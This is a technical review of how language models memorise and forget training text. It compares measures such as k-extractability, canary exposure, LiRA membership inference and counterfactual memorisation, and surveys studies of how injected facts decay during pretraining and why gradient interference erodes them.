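*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that when LiRA identifies a text as training data, the result is much less reliable if the tested model generalises well and few of the candidate texts were in its training data. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk.

### Comparing models trained with and without the text

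Counterfactual memorisation measures the difference that a text made to the model. Feldman and Zhang proposed the idea in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2021. It is defined as:

memorisation of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

Suppose models trained on the Tolvik page predict 46% of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 41%. The page's counterfactual memorisation is then 5 percentage points. Models can work out the other 41% from the rest of their training data.

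The score can be anything measurable, including loss or answers to questions, so this definition can cover all three kinds of retention. However, two models trained on slightly different data will score differently on a given page partly by chance, so researchers have to average over many models. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2022 work on extraction, rejected the definition for large language models because it can require training hundreds or thousands of them. With the Hubble models, researchers average over many randomly inserted texts instead, which takes far fewer training runs but gives less information about any single text.

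*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) argues that k-extractability estimates the same quantity but leaves out the second half of the formula, on the assumption that a model not trained on the text would never produce it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, complex passage but less so for a short one, as the 1.84% false-positive rate for 10-token continuations illustrates.

The same paper estimates counterfactual memorisation from a single training run, which is possible because the model trains on different texts at different times. Suppose the model trains on the Tolvik page between two checkpoints, and the page's log-probability rises from −210 to −200. Over the same period, the average for similar pages that the model has not trained on rises from −212 to −206. The model has improved by 6 on pages of this kind, so training on the Tolvik page accounts for the other 4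 of its rise of 10.

Repeating the calculation at later checkpoints shows how much of the gain remains. This is closely related to retainability, the share of a fact's gain that remains a given number of steps after its last occurrence. The method requires the checkpoints and the order of the training data. It also assumes that the page would have improved as much as the others if the model had not trained on it. This assumption is risky for a single page, so researchers average over many.

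### Looking at names instead of averages

Perplexity can improve while a model forgets rare names, as in the experiment by Liao and colleagues described earlier, because the other tokens outweigh the names in the average. Suppose two tokens in a 100-token passage make up the name "Hammerfest". If later training raises the log-probability of each of the other 98 tokens by 0.05, they add 4.9 to the passage's log-probability. If the log-probability of the name falls by 3, making the name 20 times less likely, the passage's log-probability still rises by 1.9 and its perplexity improves.

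Liao and colleagues proposed two measures that focus on names. M_ex tests whether the model can get from a description to a name. They give the model the 32 tokens that come before a name and check whether the name appears anywhere in the next 32 tokens it generates. M_in tests whether the model can get from a name to the text that follows. The prompt ends with the name, and the score is the share of the following 32 tokens that the model reproduces in the right positions.

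They trained a GPT-2 model with about 100 million weights on a shuffled mixture of web text, then tested it on roughly 200,000 training passages that contained names. To estimate how well it could have done without forgetting, they trained the finished model on those passages again and retested it immediately. Perplexity improved by 9%, from 26.0 to 23.7. M_ex almost tripled, from 0.53% to 1.45%.

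This is good evidence that M_ex responds to recent training in a way that perplexity does not. It is weaker evidence of how much the model had forgotten, because retraining showed it every passage again and may have left the passages better memorised than they had ever been.

Their experiment with two collections of text has a different weakness. After training on the first collection, they kept only the passages where the model had produced the right name, so the score started at 100% and could only fall. Some decline was likely even without a general loss of knowledge, since small changes to the weights can make a borderline answer right or wrong. The model might also have begun to answer correctly on passages it had failed at first, but the test left those out.

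In a further experiment, Liao and colleagues trained a model on chosen passages several times in quick succession, then resumed ordinary training on text from the same source instead of switching to a different collection. The scores for the chosen passages still dropped markedly. The passages repeated most often started with higher scores and kept some of that lead when the material was easier.

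M_ex has practical limits too. The text before a name often does not determine it, as in "Yesterday the committee heard from", so a model's failure to predict the name may have nothing to do with memory. M_ex values are also low, which makes small differences hard to interpret. In one comparison of ways to repeat earlier passages during training, repeating each batch five times gave better perplexity than repeating it once but slightly worse M_ex (0.545% against 0.550%), a difference of about nine passages out of 200,000.

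### How the design of a canary changes the result

Even with a single measure, the result depends on how researchers set up the test. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) examined this for the exposure score in fine-tuning, where developers train a pretrained model on example prompts and responses. The model learned to predict only the responses, given the prompts.

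In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code that the model had to include in its response. In some training runs the prompt contained the code, and in others they blanked it out. They then tested whether the model could recall the code when the prompt did not contain it. With 10,000 possible codes, the highest possible exposure score is 13.29.

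The median score reached this maximum by 16 occurrences when the training prompts left out the code. When the prompts included it, the median was still below 1.2 after 64 occurrences, close to the score for a code the model had never seen. The model had learned to copy the code from the prompt, and if the researchers put a different code there, it always repeated the new one. Disguising the code in the prompt, for example by replacing its digits with names of fruit, generally produced scores in between.

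A canary's score also depended on how often other canaries occurred in the training data. Canaries that occurred four times had a median score of 3.36 when every canary occurred four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others occurred more often. These runs also differed in their total number of canary occurrences. In a more controlled experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text, the researchers kept the original canaries and their positions the same and added others that occurred 8 or 16 times. The median score of canaries that occurred once rose from 4.11 to 6.99. The researchers leave the cause open. The frequent canaries may teach the model to link codes to their contexts in general, which would make the rare codes easier to learn.

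Timing also had a large effect, and its direction depended on whether the learning rate was constant or falling. With a constant learning rate, GPT-OSS-20B had a median score of 3.68 for canaries that occurred eight times early in training and 13.29 for canaries that occurred eight times late in training. When the learning rate fell during training, the early canaries had a median score of 8.76 and the late ones 1.32.

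These figures may not carry over to pretraining, where the model learns to predict every token of a document. If a web page gives a phone number twice, the model can copy the second mention from the first, but it still has to predict the first with nothing to copy from. The low scores for visible codes therefore don't show that pretraining on such a page is safe. Injection experiments often insert many texts at different frequencies into the same run, so the effect of other canaries is a more direct concern for them.

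Different measures detect different kinds of retention, so researchers can reach different conclusions about the same model. In Hubble, for instance, loss revealed memorisation with fewer duplicates of a text in the training data than word-for-word tests did.

| Measure | What it needs | Can the model use the fact? | Can it repeat the text? | Is there a statistical trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-extractability | Training text and the model's output | Not tested | Yes, for one prompt and greedy decoding | Misses weak traces |
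| Probabilistic extraction | Training text and token probabilities | Not tested | Yes, including unlikely continuations | Yes, if compared with similar unseen text |
| Exposure score | Control of the training data, and token probabilities | Not tested | Only indirectly, since a top-ranked secret may never appear in the output | Yes, for canaries |
| Membership inference | Candidate texts and token probabilities, often with reference models | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, though cheap tests are weak |
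| Counterfactual memorisation | Many models trained with and without the text | Yes, if scored on questions | Yes, if scored on exact continuations | Yes, if scored on loss |
| Causal estimate from training order | Checkpoints, training order and similar unseen texts | Not usually tested | Not usually tested | Yes, as an average over many texts |
| M_ex | Training text containing names, and the model's output | Partly, in the original context only | Only the name | Misses weak traces |

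## What happens to a new fact in the steps after the model sees it?

When a model trains on a new fact, the log-probability it gives to that fact jumps within a few dozen steps and then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) traced this pattern step by step by inserting invented facts into OLMo's pretraining.

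### Invented facts in a real training run

The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the models could not have already learned the facts in them. They took checkpoints of the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, saved after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed pretraining on OLMo's own data. At chosen steps, they replaced a small part of the batch with the invented passages.

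Forty passages appeared once, at the start. Another forty appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, in identical form. The last forty appeared on the same schedule but were worded differently each time. After these first 1,000 steps, the model trained on ordinary text for another 1,500.

Each passage had 15 test sentences with the ending removed, and the score was the log-probability the model gave the correct ending. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five paraphrased those, and five required the model to combine information from different parts of the passage. For example, one passage credits a political reform on Mars to "Zorgon's leadership", and the model had to predict those two words. The researchers did not check whether the model would produce the endings itself.

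### How large is the jump?

Because of momentum, the log-probability keeps rising for some steps after the update. Chang and colleagues therefore define the peak as the highest value within 50 steps of an occurrence. Effectivity is the rise from just before the occurrence to this peak:

effectivity = log P(at the peak) − log P(just before the occurrence)

Retainability compares what is left *t* steps after the last peak with the whole gain since before the first occurrence:

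retainability(t) = [log P(t steps after the last peak) − log P(before the first occurrence)] / [log P(at the last peak) − log P(before the first occurrence)]

Suppose the model gives Maren Tolvik's home town a log-probability of −9.2 before it trains on any page about her, and −5.2 at the peak after the tenth page. If the log-probability is −7.8 a thousand steps later, 1.4 of the 4.0 gained is left, so retainability is 35%. Because the peak is the highest of 50 fluctuating values, it is slightly overestimated, and a little of the early decline may be noise.

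In the experiment, the log-probability rose after every occurrence and fell until the next one, but not all the way back, so the gains built up. Exact sentences gained most, and sentences that combined information gained least. Identical passages produced larger gains than reworded ones, even on the paraphrased test sentences. The gains from identical passages also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were at similar levels.

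Effectivity was higher in the 7-billion-weight model than in the smaller one. It was highest for the first occurrence of a passage and roughly constant after that. Surprisingly, it did not improve with more pretraining. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one trained on 170 billion. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which could have hidden an improvement, so the researchers repeated the test with the same constant learning rate for all three checkpoints and found that effectivity still did not rise.

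Chang and colleagues infer that more data helps mainly because more facts then recur often enough to build up, not because the model learns each one faster. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts and inserted a slightly modified version of the same invented passages ten times. Later checkpoints learned less from the passages than earlier ones did.

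The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chang and colleagues measured the jump right after each occurrence, during ordinary pretraining. Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of training on a new kind of text, so their score combines the jump with the decay that follows. Neither experiment suggests that models get better at absorbing new facts as pretraining goes on.

### How fast does the gain fade?

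When Chang and colleagues plotted average retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points lay close to a straight line (R² above 0.80 for exact and paraphrased sentences, and above 0.65 for combined ones). The slope of the line is the decay constant *a*:

loss of retainability between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a · log(t₂/t₁)

A larger constant means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-weight model, the constants ranged from 0.14 to 0.26:

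| Passages | Test sentence | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Exact | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical | Paraphrased | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical | Combined | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Reworded | Exact | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | Combined | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Forgetting was mostly slower after reworded passages than after identical ones, though at the last checkpoint the difference disappeared for paraphrased sentences and reversed for combined ones. The constants for identical passages were lower at the last checkpoint because its learning rate was lower. They did not fall when every checkpoint used the same fixed learning rate.

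The formula does not give the base of the logarithm, which makes an enormous difference. With a constant of 0.25 and the full gain still present at step 1, the gain would be gone after about 55 steps if the logarithm is natural, and after 10,000 if the base is 10. The paper's table of estimated zero points settles the matter. For exact sentences from identical passages at the middle checkpoint, it puts the logarithm of the number of tokens at 11.02. With natural logarithms that would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one 4.2-million-token batch. In base 10 it is 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. (This is later than 10,000 because the fitted line starts slightly above 100%.)

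After seeing a new fact, the model loses about 25 percentage points of the gain each time the number of elapsed steps grows tenfold, so it loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

Chang and colleagues' formula gives a straight line when time is on a logarithmic axis and retainability is on an ordinary one, and the line eventually reaches zero. They call this a power law, but a power law has the form R = c · t⁻ᵇ, which is straight only when both axes are logarithmic and never reaches zero. The table below compares their line with a power law that agrees with it at 10 and 1,000 steps.

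| Steps since the last peak | Gain left, fitted line | Gain left, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 60% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 22% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 19% |

The curves are similar over the roughly 1,500 steps that the researchers observed and differ most outside that range, where the researchers had no data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report a later experiment that covers some of the missing range in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with thousands of extra documents added, nearly all of them real. They chose each document at random from a pair of similar ones, then compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on neither document in any pair.

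For documents that occurred once, 68% of the peak gain remained after 1,000–2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000–6,000 and 19% after 12,000–16,000. These percentages are too high because the first measurement came on average 495 steps after the document, when some of the gain had already gone. Measured from the same late starting point, Chang and colleagues' straight line gives 72%, 41% and 15% at the middle of each range, and the power law gives 81%, 64% and 52%. The results therefore favour the straight line, though its close match may be partly luck, since the models, texts and learning rates differed.

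Banaei and colleagues also show that researchers could easily miss this forgetting if they looked only at the final model, where documents from early in the run had left about as much of a trace as documents from near the end. Early documents had caused a much bigger jump, because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, but the model then lost more of it. The jump peaked at 0.084 per token for documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps, and 21% of it remained. For those inserted after step 20,000, it peaked at 0.022 and 82% remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018.

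Heavy repetition does not stop the decline either. In the Hubble paper, Wei and colleagues inserted some Wikipedia passages 256 times during part of pretraining. The passages' log-probability rose until the insertions ended, then fell.

### Smaller batches, faster forgetting

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. Each occurrence then caused a larger jump, as expected when the passage makes up more of the batch, but the gain usually faded faster. At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant for exact sentences from identical passages rose from 0.25 to 0.31.

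The estimated zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37, mostly because each step now processes a sixteenth as many tokens. Counted in steps, it fell only from about 25,000 to 10,750. Tokens are still the more useful unit for a rare fact, since the training data determines how many tokens separate one occurrence from the next. If a fact occurs once every 10 billion tokens, some of the gain should survive until the next occurrence with the large batch, but none with the small one.

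This comparison is limited because the researchers reset the optimiser's running averages for the small-batch runs, which made the first steps unstable, and because they tried only two batch sizes. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing at the later two checkpoints, but at the earliest checkpoint the constants for exact sentences from identical passages were the same, at 0.26.

### Is there a gap beyond which a model never learns a fact?

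If a gain fades completely before the fact occurs again, the model has to start over. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a learnability threshold, the longest gap between occurrences at which gains can still accumulate. They argue that a model will not learn a fact whose gaps exceed this threshold, no matter how long it trains, and that this explains why models perform poorly on rare, long-tail facts.

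OLMo-7B's full run takes about 557,000 steps, according to Kim and colleagues. With a threshold of 25,000 steps, a fact would need about 22 evenly spaced occurrences. But the estimated zero points vary from about 17,000 to 270,000 steps depending on the checkpoint, the wording of the passages and the type of test sentence, so the minimum could be between 2 and 32 occurrences. Small errors in the slope cause much of this spread. For a line that starts at 100%, lowering the decay constant from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the zero point from 10,000 steps to 100,000.

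The threshold of 25,000 steps is also an extrapolation, about 17 times beyond the end of the observations. The published decay constants come from passages repeated ten times in quick succession, unlike a typical rare fact. Banaei and colleagues' data supports the line up to about 14,000 steps, but not the point where it reaches zero. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps of their run kept 21% of the measured peak 20,000 to 24,000 steps later, when the line predicts 1% to 6%. By then the learning rate was close to zero, so the model had almost stopped changing. Many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so a gain that would eventually have vanished may survive because training ends first.

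Even if the line is right, it does not imply a sharp cut-off. Suppose every occurrence adds the same gain, and each gain fades separately along the fitted line until it reaches zero at 25,000 steps. The total then levels off at a height that depends on the gap:

| Steps between occurrences | Highest total, in single gains |
|---|---|
| 100 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 25,000 or more | 1 |

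In the first section's example, one occurrence raised the log-probability of Tolvik's home town by 0.4, from −9.2. About 21 such gains would bring the town's probability to 50%. The gains could build up to that level if the occurrences were 100 steps apart, but not if they were 1,000 steps apart, even though a gap of 1,000 is far below the threshold. This assumes that gains add up, which has some support. Banaei and colleagues found that the final gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of occurrences, from 0.023 per token for one to 0.726 for 32. It is unknown whether each gain also fades independently of the others.

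Real facts do not occur at regular intervals. A fact whose occurrences are far apart on average may still appear on several pages in the same week's news, and so in nearby batches, or once shortly before training ends. On the fitted line, the model would retain about a third of the gain from an occurrence 1,000 steps before the end. If the fact was already easy to guess, that could make the right answer the most likely one.

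Some facts do seem hard for models to learn. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained several models further on documents about chosen entities. The models made only small, short-lived gains on entities that had been rare in the original pretraining data, and no model ever learned some of the facts about them. But the models did not reliably retain facts about frequent entities either, which suggests that the gap between occurrences was not the only cause.

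Chang and colleagues qualify their main argument in a footnote, where they write that the true threshold may differ from the estimated zero points and probably varies with the type of fact, for instance with how many related facts the data contains. The evidence supports a weaker claim than theirs, that a model builds up less knowledge of a fact when the gap is longer. It does not show that any particular gap makes learning impossible.

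### Before a model can recall anything

Chang and colleagues worked with models that could already absorb facts from text. To study how that ability develops, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch only on synthetic biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, field of study, employer and current city. Each time a person came up in training, the program composed a new biography, choosing from 20 sentence templates for each attribute. Another five templates appeared only in testing, so a model could not score well by remembering sentences.

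The main model, with 44 million weights, went through three phases. It first learned which answers were possible, such as the 200 universities, but not who had attended which. Its performance then stayed level for thousands of steps. It began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, *N*:

steps until the plateau ends ≈ 0.43 · N⁰·⁸¹

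For 64,000 people this gives about 3,400 steps. At 128 biographies per step, the model has by then trained on each person about seven times, in varied wording, but can recall almost nothing about any of them. This differs from the forgetting in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where the log-probability rose after the first occurrence.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to attention, the part of the network that passes information between tokens. To recall where someone studied, the model has to look back at the person's name when predicting the university. Until it does, most of the error signal from a wrong answer goes to irrelevant words instead of the name. The researchers tested this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from a fully trained one, and the plateau disappeared. With patterns copied from the first 1,000 steps, when the original model was still learning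 the general list of answers, the new model learned more slowly than with untrained patterns.

The biography experiments suggest that data seen before the end of the plateau leaves nothing in the final model. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary pretraining, where the data includes much besides biographies and the model may develop the same attention patterns from other text. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with OLMo, the 1-billion-weight model's earliest checkpoint responded to new facts much more erratically than any other, which hints at a similar effect.

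### Why uneven frequencies can help

In these first experiments, every person was equally common. Zucchet and colleagues then made the *i*-th person's frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ. With α = 0 everyone is still equally common, while with α = 1 the first person in a population of 64,000 is 64,000 times as common as the last. The plateau was shortest with moderate inequality (α between 0.6 and 0.8), whatever the population size. The model learned to recall facts by training on frequent people and could then apply that ability to others.

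After the plateau, an unequal distribution becomes a disadvantage because the model takes longest to learn the people who appear least often. The best value of α for overall knowledge therefore depended on how much of the run the plateau took up. It was higher for large populations and short runs, where an equal distribution would leave little time for learning after the plateau.

Changing the distribution partway through training avoids much of this trade-off. The researchers trained a model on a small group of people first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, it recalled 94.9% of attributes. For comparison, they trained a model for the same number of steps on only 83,000 people, all equally common. That model recalled 97.7% of those people's attributes, or 63.3% of the whole population's. Having fewer people to learn at first therefore does not fully explain the gain.

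This means that frequent facts can prepare a model to learn rare ones, as well as compete with them. However, the result comes from small models and a single kind of text, and every person appeared many times in the main experiments.

### What later training on new facts does to old ones

Zucchet and colleagues next took a model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and trained it only on new people. Its recall of the original facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing some of the original people back into the training data reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

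The decline was much sharper than in Chang and colleagues' experiment, probably because the training data changed more, as Zucchet and colleagues suggest. The model also started out giving confident, wrong answers about people it had never trained on, which made the decline worse because it had to unlearn these answers before it could learn the right ones. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a toy network without attention behaved the same way. The damage therefore seems to lie mainly in the feed-forward layers, which store associations such as the one between a person and a university.

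Further training on people the model had already partly learned was far less harmful. In another experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest, and the model recalled about half of the rarer group's attributes. Training on that group alone raised accuracy on it to nearly 70%, without a similar collapse in accuracy on the more common group.

A sudden drop in recall can be partly temporary. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model two sets of biographies and then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both fell slowly from the start. Testing only during the collapse would have greatly overstated the permanent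 loss.

How well a model retains a fact also depends on the form of the training material that follows. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model, Qwen3-4B, on one invented fact and then on ten others in turn. The model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the later facts by repeating a single statement, and 44–48% when they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Chang and colleagues did find slower decay after reworded passages, but in their study too, the reworded and identical passages ended up at similar levels.

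## How does training on unrelated documents erase a fact?

A common explanation for the loss of rare facts, given in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), is that every weight receives gradients from a wide range of dissimilar documents, and these gradients overwrite what the model learned from the few documents that contained the fact. But it isn't obvious why training on documents about football or tax law should, on balance, weaken the model's memory of a fact about Maren Tolvik.

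### One update, two texts

Call the Tolvik page x and a later training text z. In the simplest form of training, without momentum or rescaling, an update on z moves the weights by −α∇L(z), where α is the learning rate and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. Multiplying each weight's movement by the slope of x's loss along that weight, and adding up the results, gives the approximate effect on x:

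change in L(x) ≈ −α ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)

The right-hand side contains a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Training on z lowers the loss on x if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative, which is called gradient interference. For example, in a model with two weights, gradients of (3, 1) for the Tolvik page and (−1, 2) for the other text have a dot product of −3 + 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on the other text raises the loss on the Tolvik page by 0.01.

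This is a good approximation for a single update. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that it generally comes within 10% of the true change in loss. It is much less reliable for forecasting what a model will forget. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how facts in fine-tuned models responded to small changes in the weights. They used these measurements to predict the effects of other small changes, with a correlation of at least 0.97, but all five of their advance predictions about which facts a model would forget failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. With Adam, the responses stopped being proportional to the size of the change after about ten steps. Researchers therefore have to recalculate the gradients as the weights change to follow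 a fact through pretraining.

### How one town competes with another

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, break the dot product down by token. Training on a token raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. The part of the effect on another prediction that comes through the network's last layer depends on the product of the two sets of score changes and on how similar the network's internal representations of the two contexts are. Ren and colleagues find that this similarity is usually positive, even for contexts with little in common. Earlier layers add a more diffuse effect.

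Suppose the model trains on a sentence about another invented Norwegian, "Peder Aune grew up in …". In both his sentence and Tolvik's, it gives Oslo and Bergen a probability of 0.1 each, "Hammer" 0.0002, and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens. The effect on Tolvik's home town depends on the token that follows in Aune's sentence:

| Next token for Aune | Product of the pushes | Effect on "Hammer" for Tolvik |
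|---|---|---|
| Oslo or Bergen | −0.080 | Less likely |
| "Hammer" | +1.020 | Much more likely |
| Any other token | +0.020 | Slightly more likely |

The last row is positive because training on a rarer town lowers the scores of Oslo and Bergen, which leaves more probability for "Hammer". If people come from each town as often as the model predicts, 20% of such sentences lower the probability of "Hammer" and nearly 80% raise it slightly, so the average product is exactly zero. The same holds wherever the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so unrelated text does not automatically weaken a rare fact.

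### Damage from pushes that cancel out

Pushes that average zero can still do harm, because they don't return the weights to exactly where they started. The next term in the approximation is curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Along a single direction:

change in L(x) ≈ slope × displacement + ½ × curvature × displacement²

When a model has learned a text well, its weights are near a minimum of the loss on that text. The slope there is close to zero, so, as *PLATE* (2026) notes, the curvature term dominates the change in loss, and moving the weights in either direction raises the loss.

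In a toy case, one weight starts at a minimum of the loss, where the curvature is 2, and each of 10,000 later updates moves it by 0.001, left or right at random. Most of these moves cancel, but the typical displacement grows with the square root of their number, to 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. The expected rise in loss is ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. If every update moved the weight the same way, the displacement would be 10 and the same formula would give a rise of 100, although a real loss is unlikely to keep the same shape over that distance.

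Over a long run, even a slight bias in one direction can matter more than all the random movement. If 51% of the pushes go left and 49% go right, the average displacement is 0.2, twice the random part, and the expected rise in loss is five times as large as it would be with no bias.

This account of forgetting comes from *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, by Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020). They found that small networks trained on handwritten digits forgot more when the curvature was higher and the weights moved further. They also point out that in a network with very many weights, a random displacement is nearly at right angles to any given steep direction. If the displacement of 0.1 were spread evenly over 1,000 directions and only one of them had any curvature, the expected rise in loss would be 0.00001 instead of 0.01.

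Forgetting is also linked to curvature in language models. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), models that learned several tasks in turn forgot less of the tasks whose training had ended in flatter minima of the loss. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds the link even in networks whose weights move too far for the approximation to hold. All of these comparisons concern whole tasks that a network had learned well.

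The loss on a fact seen only once still has a steep slope, because the model gives the right answer a very low probability. A random change to the weights is therefore about as likely to lower that loss as to raise it. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) also reports that the curvature term has little effect for individual data points. Random drift therefore explains the slow decay of a well-memorised passage better than it explains the rapid loss of a half-learned fact.

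### Why the pushes stop cancelling

Learning the Tolvik fact can itself upset the balance. The update that makes "Hammer" more likely after Tolvik's name also makes it slightly more likely after similar phrases about other people. Suppose the probability of "Hammer" after Peder Aune's name rises from 0.0002 to 0.0003, which is too high because only 0.0002 of such people come from Hammerfest. Later sentences about other people lower the score of "Hammer", on average, until the excess is gone. Because the two predictions share weights, these updates also undo part of what the model learned about Tolvik, even though none of the later sentences contradicts the fact.

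The mathematics for this is in Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. Suppose an occurrence of a text displaces the weights by *d* along some direction. Under plain gradient descent, what remains after *n* later steps is roughly:

remaining displacement ≈ d × (1 − αh₁) × (1 − αh₂) × … × (1 − αhₙ)

Here *h* is the curvature of the loss on each later batch along that direction. If the loss on later texts depends heavily on the direction, *h* is large and training soon undoes the displacement, but if the loss hardly depends on it, the displacement can last for a very long time.

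This could help explain the shape of the forgetting curve that Chang and colleagues measured. If a fact's gain lies equally in three directions that lose 10%, 1% and 0.1% of their displacement per step, the model keeps 75% of the gain after 10 steps, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. That is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. The three rates were chosen to give this result, so the example shows only that the mechanism could produce such a curve.

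Wang and colleagues conclude that an early text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow, and more if it remains one of the few on the subject. Influence here means how much the final model would change if the text were removed from the training data. Later texts can reduce an early text's influence by making it redundant, without the model forgetting anything about quantum computing.

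In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) analyse a simplified network that has been trained on a repeated text. They prove that each later training step on other texts lowers the score of the memorised token, and that the minimum total fall grows with the number of steps and with the similarity of the texts' internal representations. But they assume that no other text continues with the same token and that all the similarities are positive, which ensures that every such step lowers the score. A lower score does not guarantee a lower probability, because the scores of competing tokens may fall as well.

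In a more informative experiment, they trained a model on children's stories and repeated one story every 40 steps. The loss on this story fell at each occurrence and rose again in between. They then trained a second model in which some neurons were active for only a fraction of the texts, so fewer unrelated updates reached them. Late in training, the loss on the repeated story was lower and varied less than in the first model. This is fairly direct evidence that updates from other texts cause the forgetting, though it comes from a single story in a small model.

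### Conflict in ordinary training

In real pretraining, gains on some tokens increasingly come at the expense of others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 to 472 million weights and measured how far the changes in loss on individual tokens cancelled out:

cancelled share = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of their absolute sizes

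This share rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, as the overall loss began to improve much more slowly. At 0.95, 52.5 units of improvement come with 47.5 units of deterioration, leaving a net gain of 5. Once this slowdown began, the first-order formula also closely tracked the actual changes in loss. Because the measurement covers all kinds of tokens, it cannot show whether predictions of rare names get worse more than predictions of common words.

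Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning does damage. In a collision, a few updates conflict strongly with the model's confident predictions. In erosion, many weak updates add up because they push in the same direction, as in the 51% example. The team fine-tuned models on maths problems with written-out solutions, then gave them multiple-choice questions. Each solution pushed the models slightly towards openings such as "To solve this" and away from a bare A, B, C or D. Leaving out the most extreme updates protected the models' general abilities but did little to preserve the probability of the answer letters. Changing the format of the maths solutions worked better.

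Each document makes up so little of a pretraining batch that erosion seems the more likely danger to a rare fact. But web text is far more varied than a set of maths solutions, so the weight updates it produces may not have enough in common to add up. Researchers need to measure whether they do during pretraining itself.

### Which memorised texts does other data push against?

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, made this measurement in the Pythia models. They replaced the first-order approximation with an exact formula that also covers AdamW's rescaling and weight decay. Instead of taking the gradient of x only at the old weights, they average it along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The update is a sum of parts, one from each training text, one from momentum and one from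 weight decay, and each part changes the loss on x by:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the averaged gradient, which measures how strongly the loss on x responds when the weights move. Update size is how far this part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that lowers the loss on x fastest. It is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006. Fifteen later updates of the same size with an alignment of −0.02 would cancel that gain.

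The researchers focused on the Pythia model with 1 billion weights and chose 32 sequences of 64 tokens for each of four classes, leaving out code and repetitive text. Two classes contained texts that the final model could continue word for word for 32 tokens. The researchers called these texts "recited" if the continuation occurred more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurred five times or fewer. The other two classes were controls with similar counts that the model could not reproduce.

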